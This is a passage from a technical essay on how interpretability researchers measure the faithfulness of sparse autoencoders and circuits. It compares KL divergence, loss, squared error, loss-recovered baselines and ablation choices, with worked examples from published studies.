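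With the logit difference, the result depends on which wrong answer is used for comparison. Against the second token, A keeps 179% of the original difference and B keeps 61%. Against the third, A keeps 56% and B keeps 78%. Ranking by highest score therefore favors A in the first case and B in the second. Ranking by closeness to the original difference favors B in both cases, since B is off by 0.20 logits and A by 0.41.

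The logit difference also doesn't show how much total probability the model gives the two answers. GPT-2 small's average of 3.56 on the IOI task is consistent with probabilities of 70% for Mary and 2% for John, but also with 0.7% and 0.02%, where nearly all the probability is on other words. The probability difference distinguishes these cases (0.68 against 0.0068), but it barely changes once the right answer's probability is close to 1. If only two answers are possible and the right one goes from 99% to 99.9%, the probability difference rises from 0.98 to 0.998, while the logit difference rises from 4.6 to 6.9.

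Top-1 agreement measures only whether the explanation and the model have the same most likely token. Suppose the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. An explanation that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 counts as a failure, although its KL divergence from the model is only 0.0008. An explanation that gives them 0.8 and 0.2 counts as a success, with a KL of 0.21. KL has the opposite fault here, because it gives a better score to the explanation with the wrong top token.

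KL divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) puts the original model first, as in the formula above, which is the usual order for SAEs. This order weights each token by its probability in the original model, so the penalty is largest when the explanation gives almost no probability to a token that had a substantial probability in the model. If the model gives a token 10% and the explanation gives it 0.1%, with the rest on one other token, KL(P‖Q) is 0.37 and KL(Q‖P) is 0.10. If the explanation instead raises a token from 0.1% to 10%, the two values are swapped. The usual order therefore gives a smaller penalty when the explanation adds probability to a token that the model made very unlikely. In the three-token example, the order makes almost no difference.

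### Why loss and KL usually agree on average

The loss for explanation A was 0 only because the first token happened to come next. Let R(v) be the true probability that the text continues with token v. Then

average change in loss = the sum over v of R(v) · ln(P(v) / Q(v))

If the model's probabilities are right, R equals P and this is the formula for KL. In the example, if the three tokens follow 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, A's loss change averages (0.3 − 0.2) · ln(1.5) = 0.041, and B's averages 0.005. These are the same values as KL, so B now ranks first by loss too. KL is less noisy than loss because it uses all the probabilities at each position instead of one token drawn by chance.

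In general, the two differ by

average change in loss − KL = the sum over v of (R(v) − P(v)) · ln(P(v) / Q(v))

A gap that persists over a large test set therefore means that the model's probabilities differ from the true ones in the contexts tested, and that the explanation changes them in a way that correlates with those errors. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the same as A's. Then A lowers the average loss by 0.041 nats, while its KL from the original is still 0.041. A predicts the text better than the model does, even though it is a worse copy of the model than B.

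### Equal squared error, unequal damage

For small errors, a simple approximation connects squared error to KL. Split the error x̂ − x into components e₁, e₂ and so on along perpendicular directions, chosen so that their effects on the output don't interact. Then

KL ≈ ½ · (s₁e₁² + s₂e₂² + …)

where each s is the sensitivity of the model's predictions to that direction. Squared error is the same sum with every s set to 1. Two reconstructions with equal squared error can therefore do very different amounts of damage, depending on where their errors point.

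In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether errors of the same size affect a model's output equally, using SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 small. For each activation in about 2 million tokens of text, he measured the distance to the SAE's reconstruction. He then ran the model once with the reconstructions and once with random points at the same distances, so the squared error was the same in both runs. The reconstructions raised KL divergence and loss about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer. The gap was still more than a factor of two when he replaced the activation at only one token, so errors building up over many tokens were not the main cause. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was much smaller, between 0.9 and 1.7.

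The result suggested that SAEs make systematic errors in directions that matter. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) confirmed the result but questioned the comparison with random errors. A random point spreads its error evenly over all directions, including the many along which real activations hardly vary. Predictions may be insensitive to most of these, which would make random errors unusually harmless. Earlier work had tried to fix this by moving each activation towards another realistic one, but Lee and Heimersheim point out that this also subtracts part of the original activation, which is damaging in itself.

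Lee and Heimersheim used two fairer comparisons. In one, the error points along the difference between two real activations, neither of which is the one under test. In the other, it points along the difference between two artificial activations with the same averages and correlations as real ones. Compared with these errors, the damage from SAE reconstructions no longer looked unusual. In layer 6, the damage nearly matched that from the artificial differences at several levels of sparsity. Results in other layers varied considerably, and Lee and Heimersheim do not explain why.

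Two other studies support their choice. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) gradually moved activations towards a target and recorded when the effect on the model grew fastest. SAE reconstructions gave almost the same results as the real activations they reconstruct, though the effect came slightly later. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that sums of random vectors were a poor substitute for SAE features in its own synthetic test, and notes that other researchers found the same for model activations.

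The realistic comparison shows only that SAE errors are no worse than ordinary differences of the same size between activations. That is a weak standard for a reconstruction, since the model presumably uses such differences to distinguish contexts. Gurnee's result still counts against squared error as a measure, which gives the same score to a random displacement and to a reconstruction that does several times as much damage.

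### When squared error predicts downstream loss

Squared error can still be informative within one family of dictionaries. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest features on each token. With k fixed and only the size of the dictionary changing, they found a clean power law between MSE and the damage to predictions:

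damage ≈ c · MSEᵇ

with constants c and b. This held whether they measured the damage by KL or by the change in loss. Someone choosing among such dictionaries would reach the same ranking from MSE as from the more expensive tests.

The relationship stops holding when something other than size changes. In GPT-2 small, with 128 active features, TopK SAEs damaged predictions less than other types of SAE with the same MSE. Gao and colleagues also tested trained SAEs with different numbers of active features. Using far more than in training made MSE substantially worse but had a milder effect on loss. Both exceptions fit the formula for small errors, in which MSE tracks KL only while the errors keep a similar mix of sensitive and insensitive directions.

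The training objective can also change which errors an SAE makes. In 2024, Dan Braun and colleagues introduced end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to minimise KL divergence at the model's output instead of squared error at the activation. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that squared error rewards an SAE for reproducing variance that the model never uses. It reports that, at the same L0, end-to-end SAEs raise the loss less than SAEs trained on squared error. They also use fewer features for one high-variance direction that, after the first token, has almost no effect on the output.

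When Lee and Heimersheim tested end-to-end SAEs, they found the reverse of the 99% example, with large squared errors and low KL. As they lengthened the errors, KL stayed low up to a length of about 50 (two real activations in that layer are about 82 apart on average) and then rose sharply. A low KL at the reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that KL would stay low if the error were somewhat larger.

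### Whether the measures rank dictionaries alike

Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, provide a case in which three measures give three different winners. Instead of working at one fixed layer, ScopeSAE chooses a layer for each token, using gradients to find where the activation contributes most to the prediction. RouteSAE, an earlier method, trains a router to choose the layer. With 64 active features in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the scores were:

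| SAE | Change in loss | KL divergence | Normalised squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScopeSAE | −0.20 | 495 | 0.24 |
| TopK, fixed layer | +0.10 | 109 | 0.13 |
| RouteSAE | +0.11 | 83 | 0.17 |

ScopeSAE does best on loss, RouteSAE on KL and TopK on squared error. The KL values are far too large to be per-token averages and are probably sums over 512-token sequences, which would make the averages about 0.97, 0.21 and 0.16 nats per token. The squared errors are also hard to compare, because the SAEs work on activations from different layers.

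In wider tests, metrics agreed more on how to rank dictionaries when the dictionaries differed more. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, a standard collection of SAE tests that covers feature quality as well as reconstruction. He compared the metrics' rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation between metrics averaged 0.44 for four SAEs with deliberately large differences in design and 0.08 for four variants of a single design. These values are rough because each ranking had only four items, but developers make the second kind of comparison when they tune a method.

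Chanin also trained each of the four variants three times from different random starting points. Only 7 of 34 metrics reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. MSE separated the variants most consistently and clearly, which makes it attractive for comparing similar models, though Chanin warns that a perfectly repeatable metric can still measure the wrong thing.

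*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at the same place in Gemma-3 1B and tested how well the effects of individual features predict their joint effect on behaviour. Across 1,800 measurements for each of three tasks, the rank correlation between unexplained variance and two kinds of prediction error lay between −0.11 and 0.03. How well an SAE reconstructed the activations on a prompt was therefore almost no help in judging whether its features would predict behaviour there.

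Reconstruction measures also ignore how much of the dictionary is in use. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared a TopK SAE with their own design on Llama 3.1 8B, at about 64 active features. The TopK SAE explained 58% of the variance and theirs explained 40%, but 80% of the TopK features were dead, compared with 45% of theirs. (They trained both without the usual remedies for dead features, which probably hurt TopK.)

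### Should an explanation match the model or the text?

ScopeSAE's loss change of −0.20 means that the model predicts text better with the reconstruction than with its own activations. Zeng and colleagues regard this as a strength. They found that the SAE mostly discards parts of the activation that, to a first approximation, don't affect the probability of the correct token. Adding those parts back raised the loss by 0.33. They explain the high KL as a side effect of sharper predictions.

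The loss change was still −0.21 when Zeng and colleagues chose the layer using the model's own top prediction instead of the actual next token, so the improvement doesn't seem to depend on knowing the answer. In another experiment, they tuned the SAE's decoder to reduce KL, which fell from 495 to 98, while the loss change went from −0.20 to +0.07. They take this as evidence that the improvement comes from their choice of activations. The evidence is weak, because pulling the predictions back towards the original model's would remove any improvement over that model, whatever its cause.

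Whether −0.20 is better than 0 depends on what the explanation is for. The case for matching the whole output distribution is that the model's mistakes are part of its behaviour. If a model is 90% confident in a wrong word and the reconstruction makes it choose the right one, the loss improves, but the explanation has lost whatever produced the mistake. Loss can also hide large changes. If the model and its reconstruction both give the correct token a 40% probability but differ on the other tokens, the change in loss is zero. Increases and decreases in loss can also cancel out over many tokens, while KL values can't because they are never negative.

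The argument for using loss is that some differences between distributions may not be worth explaining. A model's probabilities for incorrect tokens contain noise and accidents of training, and an explanation needs more features to reproduce them. A fall in the probability of the correct token is better evidence that the explanation is missing something important, because training pushed the model to get that token right. Differences among the other tokens are harder to interpret without knowing how much KL divergence a harmless change would cause. Gurnee used random points to try to provide that reference level, which is partly why the choice of comparison matters so much.

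KL partly meets this objection because it weights each token by the original model's probability. Halving the probability of a token that the model gave 0.1% adds only 0.0007 nats to the KL. Average loss and KL can differ only where the model's probabilities are wrong, so the choice between them depends on whether the explanation should reproduce the model's errors. It should if the goal is to predict what the model will do, including where it will fail. A loss change of −0.20 is then a deviation from the model, much as a faithfulness score of 1.2 is for someone who wants the whole algorithm. Loss is the better choice if the goal is only to find the information behind the model's correct predictions.

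## The baseline against which recovery is measured

A change in loss is hard to judge on its own. An increase of 1 nat could be a modest error or could mean the model barely works. Researchers therefore often compare the increase with the damage from a much cruder replacement, such as zeros, and report a percentage. That percentage depends on the crude replacement as well as on the explanation.

### Three scores for one SAE

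Rajamanoharan and colleagues define

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with the SAE − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

Suppose a model's loss rises from 2 nats to 3 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces an activation, and to 13 when zeros replace it. The SAE then recovers 1 − 1/11 = 91% of the loss. Some researchers prefer mean ablation as the baseline. If that gives a loss of 5, the same SAE recovers 1 − 1/3 = 67%.

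The blog post *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* uses a third version, which needs no ablation:

2 − (loss with the SAE) / (original loss)

Here the SAE scores 2 − 3/2 = 50%. This formula is equivalent to setting the baseline at twice the original loss. The post labels the score CE_rec, which is easily confused with "CE loss recovered", a common name for the zero-baseline version. Its author warns readers not to compare the two. With a threshold of 80%, this SAE passes on the zero-baseline score and fails on the other two.

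For SAEs at the same place in the same model, all three scores fall linearly as the loss with the SAE rises, so they rank the SAEs in the same order. The baseline matters when someone sets a threshold or compares SAEs from different models or places.

The blog post contains an example with two models. Its author trained SAEs with 8 active features on the middle layers of two Pythia models (a family of open research models), one with 70 million parameters and one with 410 million. The smaller model's SAE scored 0.34 and the larger model's 0.24, so their losses rose by 66% and 76.5%. The larger model seems to suffer more. But each increase is relative to the model's own loss, and larger models usually have a lower loss to begin with. If the smaller model's original loss is more than 16% higher than the larger one's, the smaller model loses more nats and the order reverses. (The difference isn't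 reliable in any case, since the confidence intervals overlap.)

### The same percentage at different places

Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the raw losses for their SAEs on Gemma-7B, an open model from Google. The model's original loss is 2.543 nats. The SAEs below are all conventional and use 20 to 30 features per token on average.

| Place in the model | Loss with SAE | Loss with zeros | Loss added by SAE | Loss recovered |
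|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, layer 13 | 2.901 | 30.36 | 0.358 | 98.7% |
| MLP output, layer 27 | 3.708 | 26.11 | 1.166 | 95.1% |
| MLP output, layer 13 | 2.560 | 2.588 | 0.018 | 61.2% |
| Attention output, layer 13 | 2.548 | 2.557 | 0.006 | 60.8% |
| Residual stream, layer 27 | 7.788 | 12.45 | 5.245 | 47.1% |

At layer 13, the residual stream SAE scores 99% and the attention SAE 61%, yet the residual stream SAE adds about 65 times as much loss. Every later layer takes its input from the residual stream, so replacing the stream with zeros adds about 28 nats of loss. Replacing one attention layer's output with zeros leaves the rest of the stream intact and adds only 0.014 nats. A threshold of 90% would therefore let the attention SAE add 0.0014 nats but the residual stream SAE 2.8 nats, which cuts the probability of the actual next token to about a sixteenth on average.

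The last row helps show how strange the zero baseline is. Layer 27 is the final layer, so zeros there leave the model nothing to base a prediction on, and it gives every token the same probability. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so a uniform guess has a loss of ln(256,000) = 12.45, which matches the table. At layer 13, zeros give a loss of 30.36, far worse than a uniform guess, because the remaining layers turn them into confident wrong predictions. An SAE at layer 13 that reduced the model to uniform guessing would still recover (30.36 − 12.45) / (30.36 − 2.54) = 64% of the loss. That is more than the attention SAE recovers, although the attention SAE hardly affects the loss.

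The mean is not a safe alternative everywhere. For attention outputs at layer 27, an SAE with almost no active features scored 121%. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that their text was not identical to Gemma's training data, and that replacing this activation with its mean lowered the loss on that text. A mean baseline would therefore make the formula's denominator negative. The nearly inactive SAE outputs almost a constant, so its loss of 2.43 is probably close to the loss with the mean. With 2.43 as the baseline, another SAE at the same place with a better loss of 2.40 would score −28%, and one that raised the loss to 2.60 would score 151%.

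### GPT-4 at 98% and at 10%

The best-known example of a misleading percentage comes from Gao and colleagues, who trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream, five sixths of the way through the model. The SAE scores 98.2% against the zero baseline, a figure they report in a footnote. In the main text, they say that GPT-4 with the SAE in place has the same loss as a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

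Both figures can be right, because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. Researchers describe this with scaling laws, formulas fitted to the losses of models trained with different amounts of compute. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that

loss = irreducible loss + 1.5 · C^(−0.05)

where C is compute as a share of the original model's, and the irreducible loss is the part that no amount of compute removes. Cutting compute to a tenth raises the loss by 1.5 · (10^0.05 − 1) = 0.18 nats. If zeros raise the loss by 10 nats, then 0.18 nats is 1.8% of the gap, and an SAE that does this much damage recovers 98.2%.

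Here the same formula gives the score for other amounts of compute, under both the zero baseline and a hypothetical mean baseline whose loss is 3 nats above the original.

| Equivalent share of compute | Loss added | Recovered, 10-nat gap | Recovered, 3-nat gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05 | 99.5% | 98.2% |
| 10% | 0.18 | 98.2% | 93.9% |
| 1% | 0.39 | 96.1% | 87.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.62 | 93.8% | 79.4% |
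| 0.0001% | 1.49 | 85.1% | 50.2% |

Under these assumptions, a model trained with a millionth of the compute would still score 85% against the zero baseline, though real scaling laws may not hold over such a range. Nearly all the differences that matter to a model's developers fall between 90% and 100%, so a threshold of 90% or even 95% is very lenient for a residual stream SAE. The mean baseline spreads these differences out somewhat but doesn't remove the problem.

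### Compute-equivalent loss and its difficulties

Gao and colleagues therefore prefer compute-equivalent loss, the share of the original model's training compute that would produce a model with the same loss as the one containing the SAE. It measures how much worse the model has become, and it needs no ablation. It also adjusts for the fact that reducing loss by a given amount takes more compute in a better model. In the illustration, adding 0.18 nats is equivalent to losing 90% of the compute. For a weaker model with 3 nats of reducible loss instead of 1.5, the same increase is equivalent to losing about 70%.

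The main difficulty is fitting the scaling law, because irreducible loss can't be observed directly and has to be estimated from the fit. In the illustration, a loss increase of 0.18 nats corresponds to 10% of the compute. The same increase would correspond to 3% if the reducible loss were 1.0 nats, and to 17% if it were 2.0 nats. An error of half a nat in either direction therefore gives results that range over a factor of five.

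Leo Gao questioned the zero baseline in April 2024, in a comment on the post announcing the paper by Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. He guessed that GPT-2 would recover 90% of GPT-4's loss when measured against the zero baseline, though it has only a tiny fraction of GPT-4's abilities. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the paper, agreed that the zero baseline was "sketchy" and said he preferred the mean. Nanda liked the idea of a compute-based measure but thought it would be hard to make the scaling laws precise enough.

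Arthur Conmy, another author, objected that the measure takes a lot of compute because it requires the losses of smaller models. Gao replied that smaller models take little compute compared with the large one, and that many model families already include them. Conmy also objected that the values aren't comparable between places in a model, since an SAE on an attention output barely affects the loss and one on the residual stream affects it a lot. Gao answered that this is true of any measure based on reconstruction, because different parts of a model hold different amounts of important information. Conmy then withdrew the objection, noting that one could rescale the compute figure for each place.

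The rescaling matters more than this exchange suggests. If we apply the invented scaling law to the Gemma losses, the attention SAE at layer 13 keeps 93% of the compute, but replacing the layer's whole output with zeros keeps 83%. On a scale where zeros score 0, the SAE's 93% becomes 58%, close to its ordinary loss recovered of 61%. Compute-equivalent loss is therefore a good measure of how much of the model's performance survives, but judging how well an SAE accounts for one layer still requires a baseline for that layer.

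*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses the model's own training curve instead of fitting a scaling law. Its "pretraining compute recovered" is the percentage of total training compute the model had used when its validation loss matched the reconstruction's. The paper splits a model's weights into subcomponents, which recover about 82% when all are active except one that training pushes to be as unimportant as possible. The paper says this compares favourably with Gao and colleagues' 10%, the only other such figure its authors know of.

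The two numbers are hard to compare. A large model a tenth of the way through training usually has a higher loss than a smaller model that makes the best use of the same compute. The large model needs more compute to reach any given loss, so measuring against its training curve tends to give higher percentages. The 82% also comes from a test with nearly all the subcomponents active, while the GPT-4 SAE had to reconstruct each activation from a small number of features.

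Conmy defended keeping the zero baseline because it continued earlier work at Anthropic and was simpler, since a mean baseline requires specifying which data the mean comes from. Nanda added that the choice made no difference to their paper, which compares two types of SAE at the same place in the model. This defence is sound for rankings, but not for the statement that an SAE "recovers 98% of the loss", which readers will tend to take as a claim about how much of the model the SAE explains. The paper now also reports the raw losses so that others can apply their own baseline, which is more useful than any single percentage.

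### Dictionaries with random directions

Zero and mean baselines show how much damage a bad replacement can do, but not how well a dictionary would score if it had learned little or nothing about the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on both artificial and real activations.

For the artificial data, they drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and treated these as the true features. Each activation was a sum of about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones, so that both numbers matched the data. They compared each true feature with the nearest direction in the SAE using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

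When all the true features were equally common, three of the four SAE types explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of the three, had a direction with a similarity above 0.8 to only 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK, the fourth type, recovered 99.9% of them. In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three 7–9%.

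The 7–9% is less damning than it sounds. The SAEs found almost exclusively the most common features, and with the frequencies in this experiment, the most common 7–9% make up between 50% and 59% of all feature activity. The rarest half of the features together make up less than 1%. An SAE can miss those with almost no effect on explained variance. The experiment with equally common features is stronger evidence, because there the SAEs explained two thirds of the variance while missing nearly everything. (How far such failures tell against an explanation's mechanism is a separate question.)

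Explained variance was more reliable for ranking the SAEs than for judging whether each one had recovered the true features. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark of artificial data with correlated features. With 20 active features, explained variance ranged from 0.77 to 0.90 across the four types of SAE, and average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.31 to 0.64. The four types ranked in the same order on both measures. All four would have passed an explained variance threshold of 0.75, including the one with a similarity of 0.31.

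Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so the researchers built three partly random SAEs as baselines. In the first, the feature directions stay at their random starting values while the rest of the SAE learns. In the second, the directions can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions. In the third, the encoder weights, which determine when each feature is active, stay random, while the activation thresholds and the directions learn.

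Besides explained variance, they used three measures. The interpretability score is how accurately a language model can tell, from a written description of a feature, which texts activate it. The fully trained BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.90 and the version with near-random directions 0.88, but with a random encoder only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Sparse probing picks the single feature that best separates, say, positive from negative reviews and records how accurately it does so. Guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing copies feature values from one token to another, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and at leaving other facts alone. These are the other results for the BatchTopK SAEs, with 160 active features at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

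| | Fully trained | Directions near random | Directions random | Encoder random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Sparse probing | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues summarise this by saying that random baselines "match" trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But the 0.69 and the 0.73 come from different baselines, and none of the three baselines comes close to the trained SAE on every measure. Across three layers of two models, with three training runs each, the trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance and in 41 of 60 on probing and editing. Three runs are too few to show that the baselines and trained SAEs perform equally well in the other 19.

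The baseline with near-random directions is also weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers calculate that such a dictionary has practically no chance of starting with a direction that has a similarity of at least 0.8 to any given feature, so it can't learn to represent that feature closely. But two random directions in 2,304 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a feature of the model, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The dictionary's good scores may therefore mean that the tests tolerate a lot of noise in each direction, rather than that the dictionary has learned nothing.

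Fully random directions are a cleaner test of chance, and how close they come to the trained SAE depends on the measure. On probing, the trained SAE scores 0.221 above guessing and the random directions score 0.192 above it, or 87% as much. A high probing score is therefore poor evidence that an SAE learned good directions, because with tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by luck. On editing, an edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5, because it fails completely at one half of the task and succeeds at the other. The random directions score 0.054 above that baseline, about a quarter of the trained SAE's gain of 0.220.

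The editing test is less informative at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, where the trained SAEs score only 0.51 to 0.53. A baseline score of 0.49 is close to theirs only because neither does much better than no edit. The researchers advise reading each measure separately instead of combining them into a single pass or fail, and their results support this advice.

### Models with random weights

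Heap and colleagues ran a different test of chance by training SAEs on models with random weights, so that only the model was random. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions they redrew every weight at random, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix. In others they kept the trained token vectors, or used the model as it was before training began. As a control, they fed the trained model random noise instead of a consistent vector for each token.

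They also scored features by testing whether each feature's description identifies the right tokens in new text. For the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. For the smallest model, the random versions scored lower. Since the random models did better than the control, the readable features probably come in large part from regularities in the text, which random weights preserve. A good description score therefore shows only that a feature tracks something in the input.

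Loss recovered can't be used to compare SAEs on a trained model with SAEs on a model with random weights. The random model predicts badly whether it is given its own activations, the SAE's reconstructions or zeros, so there is hardly any loss to recover. Heap and colleagues therefore treat the score as meaningful only for the trained model.

One measure, how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens, did separate trained from random models. In trained models, features in later layers respond to a wider range of tokens, as expected if they represent more abstract things. In random models, features at every depth mostly respond to one or a few tokens. However, the spread is only a rough sign of abstraction, since the noise control has the widest spread.

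### Random circuits

For circuits, the natural chance baseline is another subset of the model's edges. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) used this baseline to test six published circuits. Two are in small transformers compiled from a program, so the correct circuit is known. The other four are the IOI circuit, the "greater-than" circuit in GPT-2 small, which chooses a later year than the one in the prompt, and two circuits in smaller models, one for completing Python documentation and one for continuing a repeated sequence.

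One test compares a published circuit with 100 random circuits, each built by adding random paths from the model's input to its output until the circuit reaches a chosen size. To pass, the published circuit must match the model's task score more closely than at least 96 of the 100 do, which shows at the 5% significance level that it would beat at least 90% of random circuits of that size. The test's difficulty depends on the size of the random circuits. The documentation and repetition circuits beat random circuits containing 30% of the model's edges, and the IOI and greater-than circuits beat random circuits containing 90%.

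A random circuit with 90% of the model's edges will nearly always lack something important, so beating one is less remarkable than it sounds. If such a circuit kept each edge independently with a probability of 0.9, it would contain all of a given set of 50 edges only 0.5% of the time. The result suggests that the published circuit contains edges that matter and that a random selection tends to miss some of them. It doesn't show that the published circuit is close to the model in absolute terms, or that it is as small as it could be.

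Shi and colleagues also ran three stricter tests. The first compares the circuit with the full model, and requires each to be about equally likely to score higher on a random prompt. The second requires the task score of the model with the circuit removed to be unrelated to the original model's score. The third detects unnecessary edges. They added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the path's edges and recorded the change in score. They counted one of the circuit's own edges as unnecessary if removing it changed the score by no more than this.

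Both compiled circuits passed all three tests of the ideal. The repetition circuit passed the last two, the documentation circuit passed only the last, and the IOI and greater-than circuits passed none, even though the IOI circuit easily beats chance. Removing about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges, or about half of the greater-than circuit's, had little effect on how well each circuit matched the model.

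The first of these tests is a poor measure of the size of the error. A circuit whose logit difference was 1% too low on every prompt would fail because the model would always score higher, while a circuit that was 50% too high on half of the prompts and 50% too low on the other half would pass. A claim of a close match therefore also requires a limit on the size of the error.

Finally, they removed each of the four published circuits from the model, and each removal did more damage than removing random circuits drawn from the rest of the model. But when they replaced the missing activations with values from an altered prompt, removing the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than removing everything. This did not happen when they used zeros as the replacement. With altered-prompt values, therefore, the fully ablated model, which the normalised circuit score treats as zero, was not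 the worst case.

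## What is put in place of the removed parts

Shi and colleagues' removal test showed that a result can depend on what replaces the removed parts. Replacing an activation deletes its information but also gives later components a new input, and both affect the score.

### What zeros, means and other prompts leave behind

Suppose a head outside a proposed circuit outputs a single number, which is the sum of two terms. The first is 10 on every IOI prompt, and later layers use it to predict a name instead of another kind of word. The second is +2 when the answer is Mary and −2 when the answer is John. On a Mary prompt the head therefore outputs 12, and the test replaces this with another value.

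| Replacement | Value | "A name comes next" | Which name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | deleted | deleted |
| Mean over equal numbers of Mary and John prompts | 10 | kept | deleted |
| Resample from a John prompt | 8 | kept | evidence for John |

Suppose also that the circuit puts Mary 3 logits ahead and that the head's +2 adds to this, so the full model's lead is 5. Replacing the head's output with the mean gives a lead of 3, or 60% of the original. The resampled value gives a lead of 1, or 20%. With zeros, the lead is 3 if no later layer depends on the constant; otherwise, finding it requires running the model.

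The normalised score removes the gap between 60% and 20%. On the John prompt, the full model's lead for Mary is −5, so resampling gives F = (1 + 5) / (5 + 5) = 0.6. With mean ablation, the empty circuit's lead is 0, so F = 3/5 = 0.6. The two scores agree only because the contributions are additive. If a later component squared the head's variable part, the result would be 4 on every real prompt but 0 under mean ablation, which no real prompt produces.

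A commenter on the blog post by Miller and colleagues argued that, ideally, one would run the model with many possible values in place of the removed part and average the results. Mean ablation instead averages the values first and runs the model once, while resample ablation uses a single value. In a non-linear model, the three methods can give different answers.

A description of mean ablation also needs to specify which prompts were averaged. Wang and colleagues averaged over IOI templates, separately at each token position, which keeps whatever the templates share. A mean over ordinary web text would not keep the constant 10, and Miller and colleagues agreed with another commenter that it should delete such information about as well as zeros do.

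Replacing removed parts with zeros requires no reference prompts, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. Researchers often describe zeros as the harsher choice, but the evidence is mixed. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that zero ablation required more components to maintain performance, and suggests that zeroing even an irrelevant component can push later, relevant ones into unfamiliar states. The blog post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reports that zeros usually led to much smaller circuits at a given loss. The two results may differ because a search that uses zeros can select components that happen to work well alongside them. One can't correct for zeros by assuming that they always make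 a circuit look worse.

### Whole components and single connections

Replacing a head's output changes what every later component receives from that head, while replacing one connection changes this for only one component.

In a circuit where head A feeds head B and B feeds head C, a test that keeps these three heads and replaces all the others also keeps A's direct connection to C, which isn't part of the circuit. A test that replaces connections would replace that one too. Testing a circuit by its components therefore amounts to testing a larger circuit.

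In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) needed to express circuits made of components as sets of connections. They worked partly with InterpBench, a collection of small models built to contain known mechanisms. One of these mechanisms has 30 listed connections, but reproducing its behaviour in a component-level test required 587 connections.

Keeping extra connections can also raise the score. On a task where the model copies a token from earlier in the prompt, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared keeping only the connections ACDC selected with keeping every outgoing connection of the same components. Keeping them all raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

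A finer method replaces values along individual paths from input to output, so the same head can send its true value along one path and a replacement along another. Causal scrubbing, a strict test that also checks the claimed role of each component, includes this kind of replacement. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which is why few studies replace values path by path.

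### The IOI circuit under other reasonable tests

Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of connections between heads, but they got their score of 87% by replacing heads. Miller and colleagues repeated the test by replacing connections instead, still using means and the token positions that the circuit specifies. The average score rose to nearly 150%.

This test seems to best match the circuit as described, and under it the circuit matches the full model considerably less well. The logit difference is now off by about 50% instead of 13%. The head-level test had left intact connections that aren't in the circuit, such as those from heads that attend to the previous token to the heads that copy the answer. Cutting the extra connections raised the logit difference, so on balance they must have been lowering it.

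The circuit scored systematically lower when Miller and colleagues replaced activations with values from individual prompts containing three unrelated names, rather than with the mean over such prompts. This difference was statistically clear for heads but not for connections. Replacing activations at every token position, instead of sparing the positions that the circuit specifies, also lowered the score. Across the combinations they tried, scores ranged from above 100% to below 0%. A score below 0% means that the circuit favours the wrong name.

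Wang and colleagues took the mean over around seven prompts per template. Miller and colleagues found that the score rises steadily as this number grows. They suggest that a mean over few prompts is noisy and pushes the model towards particular wrong answers, whereas a mean over many only removes information. A mean over one prompt is a resampled value, so adding prompts moves the test gradually from resample ablation to mean ablation. Resampling and small sets therefore probably lower the score for the same reason.

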